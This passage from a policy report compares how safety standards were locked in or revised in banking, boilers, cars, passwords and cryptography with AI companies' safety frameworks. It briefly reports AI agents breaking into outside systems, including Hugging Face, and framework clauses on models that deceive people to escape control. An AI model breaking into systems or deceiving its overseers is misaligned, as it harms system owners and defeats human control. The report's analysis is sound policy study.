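The United States has taken a different route. Its negotiators insisted on a floor in 2017, according to *Europe’s next chore*, but in March 2026 its regulators proposed new rules without a general floor. *US blows the floors off Basel III* treats this as a retreat. Arnal and Lannoo disagree, because the proposal would also stop the largest banks from using their own models for most purposes. The law firm Orrick (2026) describes a single system of standardised methods for banks with at least $700 billion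 in assets. A floor matters much less if banks can't use models to go below it. Banks could still use their own models for trading, however, and Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reports that the floor would be missing there too.

Banking only partly meets the test for lock-in. The banks' models were not the first practice regulators adopted, because the fixed weights of 1988 preceded them. But once the models were in the rules, they were hard to remove or restrain. Regulators knew of a feasible limit and agreed on it in 2017, yet in Europe it will not apply in full until 23 years after Basel II took effect in Germany. The banks had the data, had paid for the models, and stood to lose money from any correction. Supervisors had to find the errors model by model, and some banks had more than 100 models.

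### AI developers have more freedom than the banks had

California's law lets each AI company choose its own thresholds and tests, and no Californian official has to approve a safety framework before the company relies on it. A German bank had to use the regulators' definition of default and their formula for turning an estimate into a capital requirement, and it needed approval before using its model. If banks could still lower their capital requirements under those rules, AI companies probably have more room to lower their own safety requirements.

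Banks and AI companies have slightly different incentives. Each small reduction in a bank's risk estimates lowered the capital it had to hold. An AI company gains little from a lower test score if its model is nowhere near a threshold, but if the model is close, the score may decide whether the company can release it this month or must first spend months on safeguards. The German evidence suggests that these borderline results need the closest scrutiny. It also suggests that a test may become less reliable when a law attaches consequences to it, even if the researchers who designed it were honest and careful.

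Errors will be much harder to detect in AI. Behn and colleagues had data on more than 66,000 lending relationships in 2008 alone, so they could compare predicted defaults with real ones. If an AI company puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, there is still a 98% chance of no catastrophe in 20 years, in which case the company's estimate will look fine. Regulators could learn more by checking predictions about frequent events, such as how often users get past a model's safeguards.

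A floor would also be difficult to copy. Bank regulators could set one at 72.5% of the figure produced by their standard approach because that approach, though crude, already existed. AI regulators have no agreed method of their own for calculating how much protection a model needs. The nearest thing is the amount of computing power used in training, which the EU and California use to decide which developers their rules cover. A legislature could also use it to set minimum safeguards, for example by requiring strong protection against theft for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, regardless of the company's own test results. Some harmless models would then have more security than they need, much as the output floor makes some banks hold capital against loans that are safe.

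## When has writing down existing practice made an industry safer?

Steam boilers and cars are the best evidence that a standard based on existing practice can make an industry safer and still improve later. In both cases, the first rules drew on what makers and insurers were already doing, and later versions demanded much more. It is harder to say how much of the gain in safety came from the rules.

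### Boilers that exploded every other day

In 1880, 170 steam boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* took these figures from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. *Steam*, a handbook of the period, reports 198 explosions in 1887 and a similar yearly average over ten years. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports about 100,000 boilers in the country by 1890, so roughly one in 500 was exploding each year.

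The Hartford company, an insurer that opened in 1866, lost money whenever a boiler it insured blew up, so it sent inspectors to check the boilers. In 1888 it wrote boiler standards, and a year later the boiler makers' trade association adopted them under its own name, as Brennan recounts in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. But no state had a legal code for boilers, so makers and factory owners could ignore the standards.

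In March 1905 an older boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. ASME's histories give the date as 10 March, but *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published weeks after the disaster in the insurer's magazine, *The Locomotive*, gives it as 20 March. In response, Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. The rules included a pressure limit of 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers.

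Edward Meier, ASME's president, proposed a national code in 1911. He also ran a boiler company and was active in the makers' association. The committee's chairman was a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board, and its other members were two boiler makers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer, two professors and a mechanical engineer. The committee could draw on the insurer's standards, the makers' version of those standards and the Massachusetts rules. ASME published the 114-page code in 1915, as its 1914 edition.

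Incumbents proposed the code and helped write it, but it did more than describe their existing practices. Some boiler makers opposed its limits on steam pressure, and several railroad managers wanted different inspection requirements. One Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. They fought hard probably because the code required them to change. The committee seems to have extended the practices of the more careful firms to the rest.

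States adopted boiler rules separately at first, and each wanted its own stamp on a boiler. One official recalled seeing a boiler with 22 stamps. In 1919 state inspectors formed a National Board to enforce a single code, and by 1924 it had commissioned 338 inspectors. Forty-nine states have since adopted parts of the ASME code by law.

The code also kept changing. In the 1930s manufacturers began to X-ray welded boiler drums, and the first welded drum was certified under the code. By 2001 the code had more than 16,000 pages, and ASME had more than 800 volunteers working on it. The code clearly went beyond the practices of 1914, although its length doesn't prove that it was good.

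### How much credit does the boiler code deserve?

Later accident counts are hard to compare with those of the 1880s. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors recorded 2,087 "incidents" in 1996, more than ten times the number of explosions in 1880, but an incident can be a minor mechanical fault. Causes of death are more informative. In 2000 the Board traced only one death to faulty design or fabrication, which the code mainly covers, although six deaths were still unexplained. Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase* reports that operators' mistakes or poor maintenance caused most accidents that year.

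These figures suggest that builders largely solved the problem of badly made boilers, but they don't show that the code was the reason. Steel had replaced wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900, and insurers were inspecting boilers decades before the code existed.

An earlier case shows how easily a rule can get credit for progress already under way. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a draft paper by Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), examines steamboats on America's western rivers. Boiler explosions on these boats led to the first federal safety laws, in 1838 and 1852. Hundreds of people died in some years, but traffic was also growing very fast, so the paper divides the number of explosions by the distance passengers and crew travelled.

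Averaging their yearly rates gives about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29 and 8 in 1848–52, so the rate had fallen by about four-fifths before the 1852 law could have had much effect. It then dropped to 2.4 in 1853–57. Langlois and colleagues conclude that the 1838 law made little difference and that the 1852 law at first sharply reduced explosions, which had long been declining. Owners had already begun to install pumps that kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat was docked, when most explosions happened. The 1852 law recorded existing practice but also advanced it by requiring steam gauges. Inventors patented about 30 of them in that decade, after almost none before.

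The 1852 law probably caused much of the last drop but little of the first. The ASME code may have had a similar effect, but its size is unknown because there is no comparable series of explosion rates from before and after 1915.

A construction code also needs inspectors. In 2017 a boiler exploded at the Loy-Lange company in St. Louis, a city that required a licensed engineer on site instead of periodic inspections. One of the company's three engineers was among the dead. The city argued that on-site engineers inspected the boilers constantly, according to Claims Journal's *Experts Question Missouri City's Boiler Standards After Blast* (2017). The cause was still unknown when the article was published, so the accident doesn't prove the city wrong. But an engineer whose employer needs steam is in a weaker position to shut down a boiler than an outside inspector.

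### The first federal car standards

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required the federal government to base its first car safety standards on existing ones. Many of the existing standards came from the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose members included the carmakers' engineers. The first federal standards took effect in 1968, and critics called them weak.

Figures from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that sets the standards, partly support the critics. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates the cost of the safety equipment that carmakers had added since 1965, and how many lives such equipment saved in cars and light trucks. The paper separates what carmakers did voluntarily from what it credits to the standards.

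| Year | Added safety equipment per new car (2019 dollars) | Share of cost credited to standards | Lives saved that year | Share of lives credited to standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | $352 | 27% | 812 | 18% |
| 1980 | $570 | 54% | 4,576 | 33% |
| 1990 | $912 | 61% | 11,806 | 56% |
| 2019 | $2,428 | 66% | 40,099 | 69% |

In 1968 the standards accounted for only about a quarter of the new equipment's cost. They accounted for an even smaller share of the lives saved, partly because most cars on the road predated them. The standards then became much more demanding, and a car built to meet only the 1968 rules could not legally be sold new today. NHTSA added rollover, rear-impact and side-impact tests for fuel systems in 1976–78, for example, and later required electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids.

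Even so, some clauses went a long time without an upgrade. NHTSA did not substantially tighten the fuel-system tests again until 2005–09, and stronger roof requirements arrived only in 2013–16. Carmakers may have followed weak clauses for decades even as the system improved overall.

### How NHTSA counts lives that cars saved

NHTSA uses a model to estimate how many deaths safety devices have prevented, since prevented deaths can't be observed. Its analysts first compare crashes involving cars built just before and just after a car model received a new device. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane (2015) explains how the results combine. Suppose 1,000 drivers would have died in frontal crashes in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns cut deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Seat belts cut the remainder by 42%, to 510, and air bags cut that by another 25.3%, to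 about 381. NHTSA runs this calculation backwards, so if 381 drivers died in cars with all three devices, it estimates that the devices saved another 619.

Using this method, Kahane estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Deaths per mile fell by 81% over the same period, but better vehicles explain only about half of this. Better vehicles alone would have cut the risk to 44% of its original level, and safer roads, better medicine, less drunk driving and other changes alone would have cut it to 43%. Multiplying the two gives 19%, which matches the 81% fall.

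Simons and colleagues estimate that more than 860,000 lives were saved from 1968 to 2019, and credit the standards with 552,174 of them, or 64%. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with all 860,000, more than the agency's own study does.

The 64% is uncertain too. Simons and colleagues assume that, without a standard, the share of new cars with a device would have stayed where it was when NHTSA proposed the rule. If 30% of new cars had the device at that point and all of them had it later, the study credits the standard with the other 70%, even if carmakers would have reached 60% without it. The estimate can also be too low, because the study counts the full benefit of devices fitted early as voluntary, even though some of them did not meet the final standard.

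Fewer than 15% of people wore seat belts in 1983, and more than 80% did by 2007, largely because states passed laws requiring it. The model counts the lives saved by this increase as a benefit of vehicle technology, although many of the belts had been in the cars for years. Jensen reported for the news service FairWarning that NHTSA itself has said no database could provide exact counts of lives saved.

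The agency is also judging its own work, though not all its findings are favourable. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) notes that some of the technologies NHTSA studied, such as antilock brakes, had no measurable effect on deaths. The estimated benefits of all the safety equipment are $17.3 trillion and the costs about $1 trillion, so the equipment would still look worthwhile if the model overstated the benefits several times over.

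### What boilers and cars had in common

Boiler explosions and car crashes were easy to see. When a boiler exploded and levelled a factory, the whole town knew the same day, and engineers could examine the wreckage. Police report nearly every fatal car crash, and NHTSA has kept a national record of them since 1975, which it can use to check whether a standard works. Harm from benzene is harder to notice, because a worker who breathes it may develop leukemia years later, and neither the worker nor the employer may ever connect the two.

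Insurers also had a financial reason to want fewer accidents, because they paid for the damage. An insurer can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them, which gives customers more reason to prevent harm to outsiders. The Hartford company wrote standards before any state did. A century later, in 1995, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began its own crash tests to push carmakers beyond the federal minimum. It has chosen the tests by studying which crashes cause the most deaths and injuries.

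Both industries had a permanent body to revise the rules. Massachusetts General Court's *Board of boiler rules* reserves seats on the state's board, which still exists, for a boiler user, a manufacturer, an insurer and an operating engineer. But a standing committee is not enough, since the hygienists behind OSHA's exposure limits also had one and federal law still fell behind their list. Boilers and cars also had a way to get revisions into law, because state governments could adopt newer editions of the boiler code and NHTSA could amend its own standards.

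The power to amend a standard therefore seems to matter more than having a committee, and visible accidents probably make officials more willing to use that power. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a handful of industries that differ in many other ways. AI has some of these advantages. Engineers could study the accidents caused by agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, much as they studied burst boilers. But AI-assisted biological attacks would be too rare for the kind of comparison that NHTSA made with seat belts.

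### Why counting success stories is misleading

Boilers, cars, exposure limits and hip implants are famous cases that historians and regulators have studied because something went badly wrong or very well. The share of failures among them therefore can't be used to estimate how often after-the-fact standards lock in a weak practice. Suppose 100 industries write down their early practices and 10 of them get stuck with weak ones. If researchers write about 8 of those 10 failures but only 8 of the other 90 industries, half of the published cases will be failures, although the true rate is 10%. Published cases could just as easily understate the failure rate, if industries prefer to commission histories of their successes.

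Researchers looking for lessons about AI have mostly chosen well-known cases too. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops about banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices. The organisers deliberately picked fields where standards were well established. This is sensible for learning how a standards process works, but it leaves out industries where standards failed to take hold.

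The largest collection of case studies began in May 2023, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, offered to pay for short histories of standards that protect the public. He hoped they would help people design AI safety standards (Karnofsky, 2023, *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*). The public list has 40 entries, on subjects from nuclear power and drug development to boxing's doping controls. It includes the insurers' crash tests, but not the boiler code or the first federal car standards.

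The project did not produce a finding on lock-in. Karnofsky published the list of studies in June 2024 in *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries*. He called the studies informative but did not include the overall reflections he had hoped to write. The individual histories may contain useful evidence, but their writers chose different questions and methods, so counting their conclusions would not show how often lock-in occurs.

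A better estimate would need a random sample. Researchers could draw 200 safety standards from ISO's catalogue of more than 24,000 standards. They could then check how closely the first edition of each matched existing practice, whether a better practice appeared later, and how long the standard took to require it. Nobody has written most of these histories, probably because they would interest few readers.

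## How have weak standards been revised?

The boiler code kept improving, while most of OSHA's exposure limits did not. Two cases from computer security were more mixed. American password guidance took years to correct, and some organisations still follow the old advice. Cryptographers have retired weak methods on dates they announced in advance, but people have often kept using them anyway.

### Review cycles, amendments and end dates

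ISO reviews each standard every five years, when members vote to keep, revise or withdraw it. Many American fire codes have a new edition every three years. With a fixed cycle, nobody has to campaign for a review, but members can still vote to keep a weak standard unchanged.

Review cycles can also be slow. Suppose researchers discover a flaw one year after a five-yearly review. The next review is four years away, the committee then takes three years to agree on a new text, and companies get two years to comply. The flaw lasts nine years after its discovery, even though everyone kept to the timetable. Some standards bodies therefore allow amendments between editions. The National Fire Protection Association, which publishes many of the American codes, can issue a "tentative interim amendment" if its members agree that a problem is too urgent to wait.

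When people can't agree on a revision, a standard with a review cycle usually stays in force, so delay helps its supporters. A standard with an end date lapses instead, so its supporters have to argue for an extension. A lapse is risky if nothing replaces the old text, so it is safer to set an end date for one weak method and name its successor.

A revised standard may have no legal effect. When a US federal agency incorporates an outside document into its regulations, it incorporates a specific edition. A later edition doesn't change the regulations until the agency amends them, which may take years.

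The alternative is to cite whichever edition is the latest. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its 2025 guidelines on logging in to computer systems, does this for some secret keys, which must be at least as strong as "the latest revision" of another NIST document requires. That minimum was 112 bits when the guidelines came out, and if NIST raises it, the requirement for these keys rises too. NIST writes both documents, so it gives up no control. But a legislature that cited the latest edition of a private body's standard would let that body change the law, whether by tightening the standard or by weakening it.

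### What the 2004 password guideline said

*Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk, 2004) gave American federal agencies technical requirements for checking the identity of people who log in over a network. NIST's summary bulletin, *Electronic Authentication* (2004), describes the guideline as covering "existing and widely implemented methods", so it was largely an after-the-fact standard.

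The April 2006 version of NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* includes an appendix on estimating a password's strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. It gives 4 bits for the first character and 2 for each of the next seven, so an eight-character password scores 18. It adds 6 bits if the system requires capital letters and symbols, and up to 6 more if the system rejects common words, for a total of up to 30.

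The second of the guideline's four security levels allowed an attacker at most a 1 in 2<sup>14</sup> chance of guessing a password during its lifetime. A 30-bit password could therefore face 2<sup>16</sup> guesses, or about 65,000. In NIST's example, a system locks an account for a day after six wrong guesses and makes users change their passwords every two years. An attacker gets 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 guesses, well under the limit.

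If the same system did not require capitals and symbols, its passwords would score 24 bits, and it could allow only 1,024 guesses at each one. An attacker could make that many in 171 days, so the agency would have to allow fewer guesses per day or make people change their passwords about twice a year. The formula therefore made it easier for agencies to comply if they demanded complicated passwords or frequent changes, although the guideline required neither.

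Many governments and companies based their own password policies on this document, and NIST later received much of the blame for forced password changes. *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) reports that the document recommended a new password every 90 days, and that its lead writer, Bill Burr, regretted much of what he had done. But according to NIST's bulletin, the guideline "does not establish a requirement to change passwords frequently". The bulletin also warned that frequent changes of very complex passwords could lead people to keep lists of them under their keyboards. Forced changes long predated the guideline and had been common for more than 25 years by 2010.

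The criticism of the complexity rules is fairer. NIST gave them 6 bits of credit while admitting that it had little data on the passwords people choose. The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong* reports that Burr had looked for such data without success and was under pressure to finish. The document helped to spread the rules, even though its appendix predicted their main weakness, which was that people would put the capital letter at the start and the symbol at the end.

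### Guessing a new password from an old one

Organisations make people change their passwords mainly to shut out anyone who has stolen an old one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested whether this works. They call their paper, *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, the first large-scale study of the question. The University of North Carolina gave them scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts used between 2004 and 2009. The university required a new password every three months, with at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol.

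The researchers recovered as many passwords as they could, which left them with 7,752 usable accounts. For each account, they picked a recovered password and a later one. They then wrote a program that tried to turn the first into the second by making small changes, such as raising a number by one, repeating a symbol or capitalising a letter. The computer scientist Lorrie Cranor, whom Schneier quotes in *Frequent Password Changes Is a Bad Security Idea*, gives the example of a person who changes "tarheels#11" to "tarheels#111".

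An attacker who has stolen a scrambled password file can test unlimited guesses. Under those conditions, the program found the later password for 41% of accounts, taking under three seconds on average for each one it broke. An attacker guessing on the login page gets only a few attempts. There, a shorter list of changes broke 17% of accounts, with an average of fewer than five guesses per success. With a strict limit of five guesses, it broke 13%.

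People who had slightly altered an old password before tended to do so again, and the program broke 63% of their accounts. Zhang and colleagues also ranked the accounts by password strength, using NIST's method, and the program broke 40% of even the strongest fifth. They suggest this may be because people who have worked hard to invent a good password don't want to do it again three months later.

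These percentages exclude accounts for which the researchers had recovered no usable old password. If all of those had resisted the attack, the 41% would fall to about 31% of the original 10,374. Forced changes also helped somewhat, since the program failed on more than half of the accounts. The study found that a password change often fails at its main purpose, even when people follow the rules. It had no comparison group that could keep their passwords, so it can't show whether people choose weaker ones when they know they will soon have to replace them.

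### NIST reverses its advice, slowly

NIST had no deadline for acting on such findings. It published a draft of *Guide to Enterprise Password Management* for comment in April 2009 and retired it in April 2016 without finalizing it. In Route Fifty's *Options expand for online authentication* (2011), Tim Polk, a senior NIST computer scientist who had co-written the 2004 guideline, called the 2006 version "quite out of date" and acknowledged that people had waited a long time for a new one.

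NIST reversed its advice in June 2017, when it published a completely rewritten guideline. It explained in its FAQ that people who expect to change a password soon tend to choose a weaker one and then alter it in predictable ways. According to Bentham's Gaze, a computer security blog, the new guideline largely followed British guidance from 2015. Other governments' standards can thus supply a published alternative, and perhaps a tested one.

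The 2017 edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* said that organisations "should not" require periodic password changes, which in NIST's vocabulary is a recommendation. The July 2025 edition changed this to "shall not", a prohibition, and also forbids rules that require a mix of character types. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) explain that someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to respond to such rules with "Password1!", which attackers know to try. A password used on its own must now have at least 15 characters, and the system must check it against a list of common and stolen passwords. People still have to change a password if there is evidence that someone has stolen it.

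NIST's guidelines are written for federal agencies, and other organisations can ignore them. Hickford (2024) commented on the draft of the 2025 edition in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, writing that many security professionals he had worked with still thought NIST recommended regular password changes. He asked for a blunter sentence saying that passwords must not expire, but the final text does not include one. One person's experience can't show how common the old rules are, but it suggests why a correction spreads slowly, since people who copied a rule into their own policies may never read the next edition.

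Complexity rules fit the definition of lock-in fairly well. By 2017 NIST knew of a better practice and chose it when it started afresh, and its own formula had given organisations a reason to keep the old one. Forced changes also persisted, but the 2004 guideline explains less of their persistence. Organisations had required them out of habit for decades before NIST wrote about them in that guideline, and the belief that NIST required them probably helped to keep them in use afterwards.

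### Retiring SHA-1

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. When someone signs a document digitally, the software signs the fingerprint. An attacker who can make a harmless document and a harmful one with the same fingerprint can get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the harmful one.

SHA-1 was for years one of the most widely used hash functions. Finding two files with the same SHA-1 hash by brute force should take about 2<sup>80</sup> steps. In 2005 a team led by the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang announced a method that would need about 2<sup>69</sup>, roughly 2,000 times fewer. This was still too many to be practical, but the next year NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures by the end of 2010 and to use a stronger family of functions it had already approved. It later extended the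 deadline to the end of 2013.

In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, which anyone could download and check. At about the same time, the main web browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. An attack on SHA-1 had been public for 12 years by then.

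SHA-1 lasted even longer in other uses. NIST's 2006 guideline still listed it as approved for protocols that create temporary keys. This may have been reasonable, because matching fingerprints matter much less there than in signatures, but every remaining use gives software makers a reason to keep supporting SHA-1. In 2022 NIST announced that it should be phased out of federal systems by the end of 2030, 25 years after Wang's attack.

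### The NSA's call in December 2026

Governments are now trying to replace most of the public-key cryptography that protects online communication, because a sufficiently large quantum computer could break it. Mathematicians have known about this weakness since 1994. In 2024, NIST published its first standards for "post-quantum" methods, which are designed to resist such attacks. A 2026 executive order moved up the deadline for federal agencies to adopt these methods, from 2035 to 2030.

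On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) advised the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. It gave three reasons: the prospect of quantum computers, adversaries who are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

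An end date for an old encryption method can come too late even if everyone meets it, because adversaries can collect encrypted data and decrypt it later. Suppose the rules allow an old method until 2030, and an agency uses it in 2029 to send a message that must stay secret until 2045. An adversary can store the message and decrypt it in 2040. To protect the message, the method would have to stay secure until 2045, 15 years after the end date.

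The public can't easily judge how urgent the problem is. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, notes that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other federal offices said the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. There are good reasons to keep the details of a serious flaw secret until people have fixed it, but outsiders then have to trust the NSA, whereas anyone could check the two SHA-1 files.

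The replacements may have weaknesses too. Two days before the NSA's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Independent cryptographers said the attack would need far more computing power than existing ones, which are already impractical, so the new standards are still much safer than the methods they replace. But a government that permanently rebuilt all its systems around them could face the same problem again.

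The NSA therefore recommends "cryptographic agility", or building systems so that their owners can easily replace an algorithm. A buyer might pay for a device with more memory and processing power than it needs now, so that it can run a more demanding algorithm later. Agility matters most for the code that is built into a device's hardware to check whether its software is genuine, because owners may be unable to update that code without replacing the whole device.

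Even so, the NSA's steps would take months to years, and agencies have to do some of them in order, according to *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. Only 16 post-quantum products had the necessary federal certification in September 2026, so a process meant to keep out weak products is also slowing the removal of weak methods. The institute supports the transition but warns that agencies could cause failures if they install new algorithms on equipment that can't handle them.

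### Which revisions were fast?

The table compares these two cases with three from other industries. Each case starts in the year when strong evidence of the defect became public or the regulator acted on it.

| | Exposure limits (OSHA) | Asbestos (EPA) | Banks' risk models | Password rules | SHA-1 signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a revision | OSHA | EPA | Basel Committee, then national or EU lawmakers | NIST | NIST |
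| Who bears the burden of proof | OSHA, for every limit | EPA, which until 2016 had to show that milder rules would fail | Supervisors, model by model, until the floor | Nobody has a formal burden | Nobody has a formal burden |
| Can people demonstrate failure publicly? | Rarely, as disease appears years later | Yes, but only after many years | Partly, from data on defaults | Yes, with data on real passwords | Yes, anyone can compare two files |
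| Switching costs | High for some employers | High for some manufacturers | High, as banks need more capital | Low | Moderate |
| End date for the old rule | None | None in the 1976 Act | Phased limits, which the EU may loosen | None | 2010, later 2013 |
| From known defect to revised text | More than 25 years for most limits (1989 to at least 2014) | 35 years (1989–2024) | 4 years (2013–2017) | 7 years (2010–2017) | 1 year (2005–2006) |
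| From revised text to changed practice | No lasting revision | Too early to tell | 13 years in the EU, if the schedule holds (2017–2030) | Incomplete after 7 years, by one account | 11 years (2006–2017) |

The burden of proof explains more of the differences among the five cases than who could start a revision, since government agencies or committees could start one in all five. OSHA and the EPA both wrote stricter rules in 1989 and lost them in court because they had not proved enough. NIST, however, could change its password advice or withdraw approval from SHA-1 on its own judgment.

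But NIST had this freedom partly because its documents bind so few people. A company can ignore NIST password advice it dislikes, while an employer that disliked OSHA's limits had to obey them or sue. Giving OSHA the same freedom would therefore also give it much more power over private businesses. A legislature could instead reduce the burden only for limits that the agency had originally adopted without proof.

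The dates are also debatable. The password revision took 13 years rather than 7 if counted from 2004, when NIST predicted how people would get around complexity rules. The revision for the quantum threat would be the second slowest, after asbestos, at 30 years from 1994 to 2024, although nobody had a machine that could exploit the flaw. And five cases are too few to separate the effects of individual features.

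The difficulty of switching explains little about how long practices took to change. An administrator can turn off forced password changes in a few minutes, while website owners using SHA-1 had to obtain a new certificate and sometimes abandon customers with old devices. Yet SHA-1 certificates have disappeared from the public web, while forced password changes persist in offices. An end date for SHA-1 helped, as did a few browser makers. Once their browsers rejected SHA-1, websites that still used it would show visitors a warning or fail to load, so their owners had to switch. Offices with outdated password rules don't face that pressure because their computers still work.

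## Can the AI rules be tightened, and have company frameworks grown stricter?

OSHA left most of its exposure limits unchanged for more than forty years. Anthropic revised its safety framework eight times in less than three years, so that framework is hardly locked in. Companies' revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others, including some of the strictest. AI may have the opposite problem to workplace exposure limits, with too little to keep good safety practices from weakening.

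### Three years of revisions

The table covers the main frameworks of the three companies that published first. The entries for Anthropic draw on the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google DeepMind lists the versions of its framework by date.

| Date | Framework | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Tightened: new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Loosened: full tests every six months instead of three, and no fixed safety margin below a threshold |
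| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Tightened: measures against models that deceive people to escape control |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Tightened: new threshold for help to state weapons programmes. Dropped: promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Tightened: more on misaligned models in use inside the company. Dropped: persuasion as a tracked danger. Loosened: a comparison clause |
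| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Loosened: no required protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Tightened: new threshold for harmful manipulation, and explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Tightened: regular risk reports and public safety goals. Dropped: the promise to pause whatever competitors do |
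| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Tightened: stronger security and an additional type of capability level |
| April–July 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | Tightened: trustees can demand an outside review. Loosened: fewer staff see unredacted risk reports |

When Anthropic loosened its framework, it usually said it had learned from experience. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests because, it said, the three-month cycle pushed staff to test often rather than well. It also disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and that some of them lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Longer intervals may well have produced better tests, but Anthropic itself judged whether its reason for extending a deadline it had missed was good enough.

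Anthropic's May 2025 change raises the same difficulty. Anthropic argued that its security standard did not need to cover sophisticated insiders, because people were more likely to misuse a model by getting round its safeguards than by stealing it. Eight days later it released the first model it applied that standard to. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had thought harder about the threat or had run out of time to meet the old version. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added insider threats to its security standard in April 2026.

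Google DeepMind's revisions were mostly additions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the stronger security but finds the new governance section thin, and notes that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic made its largest change in February 2026, when it dropped its original promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind (described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest safeguards are now in the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

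Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument is coherent, but any company could use it at any time, since there will nearly always be a less careful competitor.

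In return, Anthropic promised risk reports every three to six months and a public "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not hard commitments. Such goals can still influence what a company does. One was to find ways past Anthropic's own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

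Companies have also slowed down since then. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face and it saw early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold that August. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he heads, had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

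Amodei thinks good practices spread through a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could explain why some safeguards spread without a law, but he is describing his own company's strategy, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it feared a race to the bottom.

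### What OpenAI dropped, and what came back

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the April 2025 revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. Fortune (2025) emphasised that OpenAI would no longer track persuasion as a severe danger, and would instead deal with it through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything rated above medium.

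The second change is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI also changed what it rates. The 2023 framework scored a model after safeguards, and the new one rates its abilities before them. A model with dangerous abilities and excellent safeguards could have passed under either. But the new version makes it harder to say when safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, finds the structure more sensible and welcomes the attention to misalignment inside the company. The reviewer still thinks the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that safeguards work.

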